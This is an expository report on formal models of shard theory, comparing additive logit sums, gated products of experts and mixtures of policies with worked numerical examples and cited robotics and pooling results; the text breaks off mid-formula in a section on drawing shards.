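# Formal models of shards as context-gated contributions to action selection

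## Shards and what a formal model of them has to specify

Shard theory is an account of how learning systems, including human brains and artificial neural networks, acquire the values that guide their decisions. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner introduced it in online essays in 2022. They propose that a trained agent's decisions come from many learned influences, called shards, rather than from a single goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is active in some situations and inactive in others.

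Pope and Turner stated shard theory in words, and several kinds of mathematics could make it exact. A formal model could add the shards' influences together as scores, let one influence act at a time, treat each influence as an estimate of future reward, or borrow from models of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that helps select actions. These options can predict different actions when two shards are active at once, so behaviour can in principle be evidence for or against them.

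### The definition, and what "bidding" means

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A reinforcement event is a moment when a reward signal strengthens whatever the learner was just thinking or doing. "Downstream" means that such events shaped the computations, and "contextually activated" means that the computations run only in certain situations.

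CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, illustrates this with friendship. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward centre. This triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which preceding thoughts get credit for the reward. Thoughts such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke grow stronger and spread to similar occasions. The result is a "friendship shard", which influences the person's choices when friends are around or come to mind but has little effect while the person fills in a tax return.

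The person in this story need not seek activation of the reward centre, and the same holds for artificial agents. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) explains this with machine learning's distinction between direct and amortised inference. A direct method searches for the best answer each time a question comes up, whereas an amortised method learns a mapping from questions to answers and reuses it. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network so that actions followed by reward become more probable, is amortised. On this reading, shards are cached behaviours, and the agent does what earned reward before, whether or not anything inside it represents reward.

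It is less clear how sophisticated a shard can be, and the answer affects what mathematics a formal model needs. Pope and Turner guessed that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is one. The forum topic page *Shard Theory* allows that some shards in large networks may be complex enough to model as players in a negotiation, and suggests that this might explain akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.

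Pope and Turner use the word "bidding" for the way shards affect behaviour. Their example is a baby that has often drunk juice. When the baby's juice shard activates, it fires in a way that would, in the past, have made the baby more likely to carry out plans that led to juice, and they describe this as a bid for such plans. The auction is a metaphor, with no currency and no stated rule for which shard wins. A bid may also affect action indirectly by acting on a planner, the part of the agent that puts together a course of action, for instance by calling up a memory of juice at the right moment.

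### Policies, logits, values and gates

Write s for the situation an agent is in and a for one of the actions open to it. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the function that gives each action a probability in each situation. Neural networks that choose among a fixed set of actions usually compute the probabilities in two steps. They first give every action an unnormalised score, its logit z(s,a), which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

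π(a|s) = exp z(s,a) / Σ_b exp z(s,b)

The sum runs over all available actions b. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose that someone can spend the evening with a friend or stay at home, and that the logits are 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718 and 1, with a sum of 3.718, so the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 6 and 5 would give exactly the same probabilities, because only the difference matters. The log-odds of two actions express this directly. They are the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and since the softmax denominator cancels from that ratio, they equal the difference of the logits:

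ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = z(s,a) − z(s,b)

In the example the odds are 2.718 to 1 and the log-odds are 1. Log-odds are a useful scale for comparing models because an observer can estimate them just from how often a person or a network picks each action. Equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. An influence of constant strength can therefore look large in one situation and negligible in another when measured in probabilities.

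A value function, or Q-function, is a different kind of score. It gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a situation and then following a given policy:

Q^π(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward that follows the action, r₁ is the next one and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Values are in units of reward and logits are not, so a model that bases decisions on values has to convert them to logits, usually by dividing each value by a constant τ, the temperature. If the evening with the friend is worth 2 more units of reward than the evening at home, a temperature of 2 gives a logit difference of 1 and a probability of 0.73 of choosing the friend. A temperature of 0.5 gives a difference of 4 and a probability of 0.98. The definition of a value also includes the policy π, so a value depends on what the agent will do afterwards,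 while a logit need not.

The model must also specify how a shard's influence depends on context. A gate g(s) is a number that measures how strongly a shard is active in situation s, where 0 means inactive and 1, by the usual convention, means fully active. Suppose the friendship shard at full strength raises the log-odds of going out by 1, this shift is proportional to the gate, and nothing else affects the choice. The probability of going out is then 0.73 with a gate of 1, 0.62 with a gate of 0.5, and 0.50 with a gate of 0.

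### Four questions for every model

Saying that the friendship shard "bid for" an evening out doesn't specify what activates the shard, what it then contributes, how its contribution combines with those of other active shards, or how reinforcement changes it. A formal model has to specify all four, and the verbal theory specifies none of them completely.

Whether a shard activates depends on the inputs to its gate. The gate might respond to raw sensation, such as the sight of a juice bottle, or to a concept in the agent's world model (its internal picture of how things are and what would follow from its actions), such as juice out of view behind the baby. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, also counts predictions as part of the context, so the expected result of an action can activate a shard. It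 describes shards as sparse, meaning inactive most of the time, because a computation reinforced in one context recurs only in relevantly similar ones. Which contexts are similar enough depends on how the network generalises, which the definition does not specify.

A gate of one half is also ambiguous. It may mean that the shard applies half its full shift, or that it controls the choice half of the time. These two kinds of gate are hard to tell apart when the shard's influence is weak. For the friendship shard above, with an even choice whenever the shard is not in control, half the shift gives a probability of 0.622 and control half of the time gives 0.616, so distinguishing them would take a very large number of observations. If the same shard had a full-strength shift of 4, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.74.

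In the simplest model, an active shard contributes a preference term u(s,a), a score for each action. It could instead contribute a complete policy or a value function. If shards bid for plans, the natural contribution is a score for a whole sequence of actions, and a preference over sequences does not automatically determine a preference over the next action.

The verbal theory is least specific about how shards combine. Lawrence Chan, whose December 2022 summary became a standard statement of the theory, found that it makes no specific claims about the form of the bids, the weight of each shard, or how bids add up to an action. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* gives a more definite account, in which the active shards run largely independently and each produces large log-probabilities for the actions it favours. The last layer of the network adds these together and applies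 a softmax over actions. Chan's toy example, given in a footnote, instead applies the softmax over shards. Each shard has a single logit, and the softmax of those logits determines the probability that the agent follows that shard.

The difference affects behaviour. For example, two shards might each give the evening out a probability of 0.73 on their own. If their log-odds add, the total is 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. If the agent follows only one of the shards, the probability stays at 0.73, however the agent chooses between them. Two careful readers of the same essays arrived at these different models, and apparently neither saw this as a disagreement.

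The shared assumption about learning is that reinforcement strengthens the computations that preceded it. A formal model must also specify whether reinforcement strengthens the gate, so that the shard activates in more contexts, or the contribution, so that the shard has more influence where it is already active. It must also specify whether updating one shard changes the others. Chan's summary includes an example whose outcome depends on these choices. A "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from the sweet shop keeps the sweet-eating shard from activating there and being reinforced, so the sweet-eating shard's share of control shrinks as other shards grow.

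The boundary of a shard is also unclear. An agent may do something useless just before it does something that earns reward, and credit assignment will probably strengthen both. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* counts as shards only those computations that were useful for reaching reward, which excludes the useless habit even though it affects behaviour like any other. Pope and Turner's wording seems to include the habit, since it is downstream of a reinforcement event. The more inclusive reading is safer for a model that has to predict what the agent does.

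### The calls for a formalism

Chan, who was outside the group around Pope and Turner but sympathised with many of its intuitions, found neither a precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for identifying shards from a description of an agent. He asked for a formalism, even a toy one, and for experiments that would find shards in small trained networks. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, written without first reading Chan to keep it independent, reaches much the same conclusion. It describes shard theory as a "bag of related claims" that does not yet make enough concrete, formalised predictions to count as a theory of how trained agents form values.

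In an online exchange, a critic objected that Turner used words such as "motivations" without defining them, so nobody could tell which rival claims his own excluded. As far as the critic could tell, shards might be subagents with utility functions that switch on in certain contexts. The critic also thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory had come from outside Turner's team. Turner replied that his predictions about where a maze-solving network would go, and when it would pursue the cheese in the maze, were specific enough to grade even though the intuitions behind them were informal. He agreed that shard theory as a whole needed more precision. He described the maze project as his attempt to supply it, and thought the work had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a shard-based agent.

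That definition did not grow into a general theory, and Turner explained why in a later thread. Another critic had complained that shard theory mostly restated the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics, and that its advocates ignored the interesting question of how rational agents emerge from such collections. Turner answered that he had written about that question and had more to write, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material. He felt that people dismissed the ideas as already known without understanding them, and that he was failing to get his intuitions across. Theoretical progress had also come to seem less important to him while he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several situational shards. In an earlier reply, quoted in the same thread, he had granted that there was a substantial gap between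 the simple shards at the start of the story and the agent-like ones at the end, and mentioned that he was writing pseudocode for how shards might plan. He stopped because of morale and priorities, which doesn't suggest that a formalism is impossible.

Others have since made partial proposals. One, which draws on research from 2025, starts from the phrase "similar historical reinforcement events". It would take the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and train a sparse autoencoder on them, a network that learns to rebuild each input from a small number of recurring components. Each component would count as a shard. This gives "similar" a computable meaning, but it does not address how active shards combine. Its proposer called the choice of definitions somewhat arbitrary, worried that parameter updates might be too large to process this way, and left the experiment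 for someone else to try.

By late 2026 there was still no agreed formalism for shards. In March of that year a forum user asked *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* and treated Chan's nine theses from 2022 as the statement of the theory. One respondent judged that the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well but does not rule out that later systems become maximisers of some goal. The clearest evidence that a formalism is missing is *Team Shard*, a page for the winter 2027 cohort of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. It advertises the group that Turner runs with Alex Cloud of Anthropic, invites theory-minded applicants to help "formalize shard theory itself", and suggests that the theory may be ready for a firmer mathematical basis. For now the candidate models come largely from older work in reinforcement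 learning, statistics and neuroscience, where researchers studied how several influences produce one action for reasons of their own.

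## Shards as terms added to action scores

The simplest way to make the bidding metaphor exact is to treat each bid as a number added to an action's logit. The additive model gives every shard i a gate g_i(s) and a preference term u_i(s,a), multiplies the two, and adds the products to a baseline:

z(s,a) = b(s,a) + Σ_i g_i(s) · u_i(s,a)

The baseline b(s,a) is the logit the action would have if every shard were inactive. It includes whatever the modeller does not want to count as a shard, such as a fixed tendency to turn left. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a similar model, in which the last layer of a network adds up the scores that separate shards produce.

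### What follows from adding

Take two actions, a and a′. Their log-odds are the difference of their logits:

ln [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = b(s,a) − b(s,a′) + Σ_i g_i(s) · [u_i(s,a) − u_i(s,a′)]

Each shard appears in exactly one term of the sum, so opening shard 1's gate from 0 to g₁ shifts the log-odds of a over a′ by g₁ · [u₁(s,a) − u₁(s,a′)], regardless of the other shards' gates and preferences. If shard 1 alone shifts the log-odds by d₁ and shard 2 alone shifts them by d₂, the two together shift them by d₁ + d₂. The model's main prediction is therefore that the interaction contrast, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is zero.

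The prediction that shards' contributions add holds for log-odds but not for probabilities. If two shards each add 2 to the log-odds of an action that starts at a probability of 0.50, the first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second only from 0.88 to 0.98. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might conclude that the first shard had weakened the second.

Under this formula, a shard changes the relative probability of two actions only if it adds different amounts to their logits. A shard that adds 3 to only the logit of eating makes turning left and turning right both less likely, but leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Adding the same constant to all of a shard's preferences has no effect on the action probabilities.

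Testing the prediction requires changing one gate while everything else stays fixed, which is difficult because showing an agent a new object may open one gate, partly close another and alter the baseline. And if the modeller may choose any functions for the gates and preferences, the sum can reproduce any policy that gives every action nonzero probability. The model is testable only if something other than the fit to behaviour determines what the shards are and when they are active.

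### Doughnuts, mirrors and how contexts combine

An early attempt to attach numbers to shards is *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an online post from 2022. Its starting point is that nobody can easily prove a shard-theoretic explanation wrong while the theory has no quantities in it. The post imagines an agent with two shards. One bids for actions likely to lead to doughnuts, and the other bids for actions likely to keep the agent thin. Their bidding power depends on the context:

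| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

The post has no rule for turning bids into actions, but the additive model can supply one. For example, an agent can either go for a doughnut or walk away, with a baseline of zero. Each shard's gate is its bid divided by 10. The doughnut shard's preference is +1 and the thinness shard's is −1, both in log-odds of going for the doughnut. A gate of 1 is a shard's strength in its strongest single context, but gates can exceed 1.

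If one doughnut is in the room, another is next door, and bids from different contexts add, the doughnut shard's bids total 10 + 5 = 15 and the thinness shard's total 1 + 1 = 2. The log-odds are 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the agent goes for a doughnut with probability 0.79. A mirror adds 1 to the doughnut shard's total and 10 to the thinness shard's, which lowers the log-odds to 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the probability to 0.60.

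The post leaves open whether contexts should add or multiply. If they multiply, the two doughnuts give the doughnut shard 10 × 5 = 50 bids and the thinness shard 1 × 1 = 1, so the log-odds become 4.9 and the probability 0.993. A small experiment could distinguish the two rules. A doughnut next door, on its own, raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.4 under either rule. If there is already a doughnut in the room, the one next door raises the log-odds by 0.4 if contexts add (from 0.9 to 1.3) and by 4.0 if they multiply (from 0.9 to 4.9).

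Neither outcome would count against the additive model, because the question is how several cues open one gate, and the model allows a gate to be any function of the situation. The model predicts no interaction between shards, but two cues that feed the same shard may interact to any degree. An experimenter who finds that two cues interact therefore has to work out whether they act on one shard or two before drawing any conclusion.

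A third possibility, which the post describes as the most likely, is that repeated cues count for less each time. A second doughnut in the room probably adds less than the first, and a doughnut next door matters little once there is one within reach. The post proposes to settle such questions by training an agent in a gridworld whose squares each hold a doughnut, a mirror or nothing. Eating a doughnut would give a reward of +1 immediately and −10 several steps later, and avoiding a room containing a doughnut would give about +0.5. These rewards are meant to produce something like the two shards. The post reports no results from this experiment.

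The discussion under it does give conditions under which the account fails. Given a set of proposed shards and contexts, the account is wrong if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the only function that works amounts to a list of the agent's move in every situation. The second condition matters more, since with enough freedom some function will always fit.

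### Adding logits is multiplying policies

The additive model has an equivalent form that is older than shard theory. Turn each shard's preference term into a policy of its own, the one the agent would follow if that shard were fully active and nothing else influenced the choice:

p_i(a|s) = exp u_i(s,a) / Z_i(s), where Z_i(s) = Σ_c exp u_i(s,c)

Do the same for the baseline to get p₀, with normaliser Z₀. Now raise each shard's policy to the power of its gate and multiply everything together:

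p₀(a|s) · Π_i p_i(a|s)^g_i(s) = exp[b(s,a) + Σ_i g_i(s) · u_i(s,a)] / [Z₀(s) · Π_i Z_i(s)^g_i(s)]

The numerator is exp z(s,a), the exponential of the additive model's logit. The denominator depends on the situation but not on the action, because each Z_i is a sum over all actions. It therefore scales every action's score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are normalized to sum to 1, leaving the softmax of the additive logits. Conversely, for any set of policies with no zero probabilities, setting u_i = ln p_i turns their weighted product into a sum of logits.

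Two shards might each assign a probability of 0.73 to going out for the evening and 0.27 to staying in. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.533 for going out and 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.073 for staying in. Rescaled to sum to 1, these products give going out a probability of 0.88. Adding the shards' log-odds of 1 and 1 gives the same probability. A gate of 0 turns a shard's policy into a factor of 1 for every action, so an inactive shard has no effect on the result.

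Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, gave this construction its usual name, a product of experts. His experts were models of data such as images, and he combined them by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising. He pointed out that the factors must be positive but need not be probabilities, so a shard can contribute an unnormalised score for each action without having a complete policy.

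Hinton's main argument for products was that they can be more sharply concentrated than any of their parts. For modelling sentences, one expert might enforce agreement of tenses, another agreement in number, and a third the usual order of adjectives. Each on its own would allow many bad sentences, but few bad sentences satisfy all three. A mixture, which averages the experts' probabilities, cannot be sharper than its members. Hinton also described a product as a process in which each expert independently generates a candidate, repeated until all the candidates match. For shards with gates of 1, this would mean that the agent acts only on a proposal that every active shard has made.

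The restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of network in Hinton's paper, looks a good deal like a set of shards. It has one visible and one hidden layer, and each hidden unit is an expert that is either on or off. When a unit is on, its connection weights specify log-odds for the visible units, and when it is off it favours no visible pattern. However, the hidden units respond to the same visible pattern whose probability they help determine, whereas the situation has to settle a shard's gate before any action exists.

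### Gated products in simulated bodies

Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, built a gated product of policies into a learning system. MCP stands for multiplicative compositional policies. The system controls simulated animals and people, and it combines k learned policies called primitives. With c for the goal the character currently has, its policy is

π(a|s,c) = (1 / Z(s,c)) · Π_i π_i(a|s)^w_i(s,c)

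The weights w_i are gates between 0 and 1, and they need not sum to 1. The primitives receive only the body's state, while the gating function also receives the goal. Peng and colleagues withheld the goal from the primitives so that no single primitive could handle every goal.

An action here is a set of target rotations for the character's joints, so each primitive gives a Gaussian distribution for every joint, with a mean μ_i and a variance v_i. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a downward parabola, and a weighted sum of parabolas is another parabola, so the product is Gaussian too. For each joint,

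μ = (Σ_i w_i μ_i / v_i) / (Σ_i w_i / v_i) and v = 1 / (Σ_i w_i / v_i)

Suppose one primitive proposes a knee angle of 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and another proposes 30 degrees with a variance of 4. With both gates at 1, the combined mean is 14 degrees and the variance is 0.8. If the first gate drops to 0.25, the mean becomes 20 degrees. The second primitive therefore moves the average action by 4 degrees when the first gate is 1 and by 10 degrees when it is 0.25, although it shifts the log-odds of any two particular angles by the same amount in both cases. Someone who tested the additive model by measuring average actions would find an interaction between the primitives, but the model predicts this interaction.

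Multiplying Gaussian action distributions can produce a bad compromise. If one primitive steers left around a tree and another steers right, the product of their Gaussians is centred on the tree. Scoring a list of separate actions avoids this, because "straight ahead" gets a high score only if some shard or the baseline gives it one.

Peng and colleagues trained eight primitives to imitate recordings of walking and turning, then froze them and trained a new gating function for each new task. The scores below are average returns on a scale from 0 to 1, from three training runs per method. The mixture activates one primitive at a time, and the latent-space model feeds a learned code into a single pre-trained policy.

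| Task | Training from scratch | Mixture | Latent-space model | Gated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walks in a set direction | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Two-legged robot carries a box | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.456 | 0.575 |
| Humanoid dribbles a ball | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.751 | 0.805 |
| Tyrannosaurus dribbles a ball | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.781 |
| Ant runs in directions held out of pre-training | 0.951 | not reported | 0.745 | 0.812 |

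The methods hardly differ on simple walking, but only the gated product worked on the hardest task, which used a tyrannosaurus with 55 degrees of freedom. On the ant's held-out directions, the gated product did worse than training from scratch, presumably because the frozen primitives constrained it more than they helped. The primitives also specialised, with one most active while the walking character stood on its left leg and another while it stood on its right. This division appeared across repeated runs.

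Peng and colleagues use "additive model" for the mixture, because a mixture adds probabilities. The additive model in this report is the one they call multiplicative.

These results bear on shards only indirectly, because the researchers built the product into the architecture. The experiments show that context-gated products can be learned and can work well, but not that a network trained without that structure would develop it. Part of the advantage also comes from actions that have separately controllable parts. A primitive with a small variance for the legs and a large one for the arms controls the legs and lets other primitives control the arms, so a character can walk and carry something at the same time. The choice between eating a doughnut and walking away can't be divided in this way.

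### The case for logarithmic pooling

A more general argument for adding logits comes from Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model a network as a group of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution P_i over outcomes such as the next word. They then compare two standard rules for merging such distributions, with weights β_i that sum to 1:

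Linear pool: P(o) = Σ_i β_i P_i(o)

Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) · Π_i P_i(o)^β_i

The linear pool is a mixture, and the logarithmic pool is a weighted product of experts. Most modern networks that choose among options end in a linear layer followed by a softmax, and in any such network an additive split of the logits is a logarithmic pool. On this view, any component that makes its own contribution to the final layer already takes part in a logarithmic pool.

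Pooling weights must sum to 1, so two subagents that each give an outcome probability 0.73 still give it 0.73 when pooled equally. Two shards that would each give it 0.73 alone give it 0.88 together when both gates are 1. Matching that result requires sharpening each subagent's distribution to 0.88 before pooling. In general, if the gates sum to G, the translation multiplies every preference term by G and divides every gate by G. This leaves the logits unchanged, but the subagents then change with the situation because G does. If the subagents stay fixed instead, raising one shard's weight lowers the others', and shifts in log-odds are no longer independent. Lee and colleagues avoid the issue by analysing a single moment with the context held constant.

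The two rules also differ in whether a single member can veto an outcome. The logarithmic pool is the distribution that minimises Σ_i β_i KL(P‖P_i), and the linear pool minimises Σ_i β_i KL(P_i‖P). Here KL(P‖Q) = Σ_o P(o) ln [P(o)/Q(o)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly Q predicts outcomes drawn from P. The first quantity becomes very large when the pool gives substantial probability to an outcome that some member gives almost none. Any member with positive weight can therefore veto an outcome by giving it probability zero. In the additive model, a large negative preference comes close to a veto. If an action starts at even odds and one shard shifts its log-odds by +1 while another shifts them by −10, its probability is about 0.0001. An even mixture of the two shards' policies would still give it a probability of 0.37.

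Lee and colleagues then ask when every member benefits from being in the pool. Each subagent's welfare from an outcome is ln P_i(o), the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. They choose this measure because training with the usual loss function makes networks maximise log-probability. A subagent benefits if its expected welfare is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when it does so alone. Their main results are that:

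- with only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions cannot both be at least as well off in a logarithmic pool, with one of them better off;
- with three or more outcomes, there are subagents that all strictly gain from a logarithmic pool;
- under a linear pool, no group of differing subagents can all come out at least as well off, however many outcomes there are.

The doughnut example falls under the first result. For two outcomes, a subagent that gives the first outcome probability x_i gains (x − x_i) · ln [x_i/(1 − x_i)] when the pool gives that outcome probability x. The doughnut shard has x_i = 0.73 and the thinness shard has x_i = 0.27. An even pool gives x = 0.5, so each shard loses 0.23.

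A third option can change this. Suppose two shards both give dinner with a friend a probability of 0.899. One gives 0.1 to the arcade and 0.001 to the library, and the other does the reverse. The even logarithmic pool gives dinner 0.978 and the other two 0.011 each, and each shard gains about 0.13. The linear pool leaves dinner at 0.899 and splits the rest evenly, so each shard loses about 0.23. The logarithmic pool does better because each shard's low score for the other's second choice reduces that option's probability, which leaves more for dinner, the option both favour.

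This is weaker evidence about trained networks than it looks. Reinforcement selects for reward, regardless of whether each component is better off by its own score. The welfare measure also favours pools that concentrate probability on a subagent's preferred outcome, the sharpening Hinton had already described. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups of subagents, no choice of weights makes every member better off. They also prove that a distribution can be split into any number of distinct subagents, and they state that the components need not correspond to identifiable circuits in a network.

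The argument from architecture is the stronger of the two, but its weakness is that shards may interact before the final layer. That layer does add its inputs, but what one shard sends to it may depend on what another shard did several layers earlier. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* treats this as an empirical question. In a residual network, where each layer adds its output to a running total, the additive design might encourage separate circuits. Language models built this way do contain some circuits that researchers can isolate, while the image network Inception V1 looks much more entangled. Alternatively, the network might be "one big circuit", in which every reward event slightly alters everything. When the essay appeared in 2022, its author knew of almost no studies of how large networks trained by policy gradients work internally.

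### What the sum leaves out

In the additive model, a shard can lower the score of an action that another shard favors, but it cannot inhibit the other shard by making it less active. Suppose instead that the thinness shard halved the doughnut shard's gate whenever a mirror activated the thinness shard. In the room with the mirror and the two doughnuts, the log-odds would then be 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 instead of 0.4, and the probability of going for a doughnut would be 0.40 instead of 0.60. The interaction contrast would be −0.8. The essay suggests that coalitions of shards might form through an interaction of the opposite sign, in which the early parts of one shard's circuit feed positive activation to another's, so that the two become active together and their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Either interaction could be written as an extra term containing the product of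 the two gates, but then the shards' shifts would no longer be independent.

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether one shard inhibits another. A mirror could activate the thinness shard, which then suppresses the doughnut shard, or it could close the doughnut shard's gate directly. The agent walks away from the doughnut equally often in both cases, but only the second is consistent with the additive model. Telling them apart requires activating the thinness shard without a mirror, for example by changing the network's internal activations.

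Saturation raises a similar problem. With the bids in the table and contexts that add, a room with ten doughnuts gives log-odds of 9, so the agent would walk away about once in 8,000 visits. Capping each gate fixes this and keeps the model additive. Peng and colleagues do this by limiting their weights to between 0 and 1. Capping the total would make the model non-additive. If the log-odds could never exceed 2, two shards worth 1.5 each would together produce 2 instead of 3, and the interaction contrast would be −1.

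The model's largest omission is planning. A preference term scores the next action, so a shard that favours doughnuts two rooms away must already have a score for the correct door, and the model does not explain where that score comes from. A comment on *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* suggests that shards may influence behaviour in two ways. A reflexive shard, such as one that makes a person lick a lollipop on seeing it, bids directly for an output. Others bid for control of a local optimiser, which then finds the output that scores best by the competing shards' standards. The additive model describes the first kind directly, but for the second, the shards' scores would have to apply to the candidates that the optimiser considers, and a sum over candidates need not produce the same behaviour as a sum over next actions. The 2022 post on bidding adds that shards might have access to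 one another's plans and perhaps even ways to commit themselves in advance, which a fixed score for each action cannot represent. Its author thought this was certainly true of humans but perhaps beyond existing artificial agents.

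## Shards as a mixture in which one influence acts at a time

In ordinary talk about shards, one shard is active now and the others are not. The additive model fits this poorly, because every shard with an open gate contributes to every choice. A mixture fits it much better. It gives each shard a complete policy π_i(a|s) and a weight w_i(s), and it averages the policies' probabilities:

π(a|s) = Σ_i w_i(s) · π_i(a|s), with w_i(s) ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i(s) = 1

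The same formula describes an agent that draws one shard at random, with probability w_i(s), and then follows only that shard's policy. Some shard must act in every situation, so a mixture also needs a default policy to take any weight the other shards leave over.

The weight w_i(s) is the share of occasions on which shard i decides. When a shard's weight is 1, the agent behaves exactly as it would if that shard were its only influence. The mixture's probability for an action always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that any single shard gives it, so in the earlier example of the tree, the agent steers left or right.

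Roboticists have long used mixtures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, traces the mixture of experts to 1991 and describes uses such as hitting a table-tennis ball. It discusses the product of experts alongside the mixture, but leaves its use in imitation learning to future work.

### One choice under both rules

Suppose someone has a free evening and a deadline. The friendship shard strongly favours a long dinner out, the work shard strongly favours staying at the desk, and both give a fair probability to a quick coffee with the friend before going back to work.

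| | Dinner | Desk | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship shard alone | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Work shard alone | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.29 |
| Product, weights of one half | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Product, weights of one | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

The mixture gives coffee 0.29 because both shards give it 0.29. The product adds the shards' log-odds instead. The friendship shard favours dinner over coffee with log-odds of 0.88, but the work shard favours coffee over dinner with log-odds of 3.37. With weights of one, the sum is 2.49 in favour of coffee, or odds of 12 to 1. The mixture loses this information because a shard's probabilities for its second and third choices have no effect while another shard is in control.

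The product doesn't always favour the middle option. Coffee is more likely than dinner only if the probability each shard gives it exceeds the geometric mean of the two probabilities they give dinner, √(0.70 × 0.01) = 0.084. If each shard gave coffee 0.05 and its own favourite 0.94, the product with weights of one would give coffee 0.12 and each extreme 0.44. Under both rules, the person would then usually go to dinner or to the desk.

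The gated product of Peng and colleagues benefited from separately controllable body parts, but a mixture has difficulty with them because only one shard can act at a time. An agent with five ways of moving its legs and four ways of using its arms needs nine shards under a product, if each shard leaves the other limbs alone. Under a mixture it needs twenty, one for every combination, because the shard in control must determine the whole body's movement.

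### Vetoes, floors and shares

All the terms in the mixture are zero or positive, so dropping all but one can only lower the total:

π(a|s) ≥ w_i(s) · π_i(a|s)

Each shard thus guarantees a minimum probability to every action it favours. With equal weights, dinner has a probability of at least 0.35 whatever the work shard's policy is. Suppose the work shard lowers its probability for dinner from 0.01 to one in a million and moves the difference to the desk. Dinner's probability falls from 0.355 to 0.350 under the mixture. Under the product with weights of one half, it falls from 0.18 to 0.002, so the work shard almost rules out dinner. *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation* (2024) describes the product as an "and" operation and uses a mixture to join policies that each dominate in their own region of a task.

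The floor is a problem for an agent with one dangerous shard, because the other shards can't override that shard when it is in control, however strongly they oppose its action. They can only reduce how often it gets control.

Strengthening one shard also lowers the weights of the others. Suppose the friendship shard has a weight of 0.50, the work shard 0.30 and the default policy 0.20, and that the weights come from a softmax over shard strengths, as in Chan's toy example. Adding 1.1 to the friendship shard's strength raises its weight to 0.75 and halves the other two, to 0.15 and 0.10. The work shard now decides half as often, although its own strength hasn't changed. Inhibition between shards is therefore unavoidable in this model, whereas the additive model needs an extra term to express it. Chan's example of the health shard and the sweet shop has the same feature.

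An indifferent shard adds nothing to the log-odds in the additive model, but in a mixture it dilutes the other shards. For example, an option's probability falls from 0.98 under one shard to 0.74 when an indifferent shard takes half the weight.

Mixtures can produce an interaction contrast of either sign. Take two options at even odds under the default policy, and two shards that would each give the first option a probability of 0.98, or a log-odds of about 4. If each shard alone takes full control, and they share control when both are active, the probability stays at 0.98 and the contrast is 4 − (4 + 4) = −4. If each shard instead takes half the weight from the default policy, one shard alone gives 0.74 and both together give 0.98, so each adds exactly 0.24 to the probability. The contrast is then 4 − 2.1 = +1.9. An experimenter therefore has to know or estimate where a shard's weight comes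 from before using a measured contrast as evidence for or against a mixture.

### When the agent draws a shard

The formula gives the probabilities for a single choice but does not specify how long a drawn shard stays in control. If two shards have equal weights and the agent draws again at every step, the probability that it follows the same shard for ten steps in a row is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If it draws only once, at the start of an episode, it follows the same shard throughout.

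This matters most when a goal takes several steps to reach. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor, with juice ten steps to the left and a friend ten steps to the right, and each shard always moves toward its own goal. An agent that draws a shard once arrives in ten steps. With equal weights, an agent that redraws at every step takes a random walk and needs 10² = 100 steps on average to reach either end. Weights that rise as a goal gets closer would help, because each step toward the juice would then make the next one more likely. An agent could also keep each shard it draws for a random time, averaging, say, twenty steps.

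The two kinds of draw can produce identical choices at the first step and different ones afterwards. If the agent draws once, its first action is evidence about which shard is in control. After a series of actions, an observer's probability for shard i is proportional to

w_i · π_i(a₁|s₁) · π_i(a₂|s₂) · …

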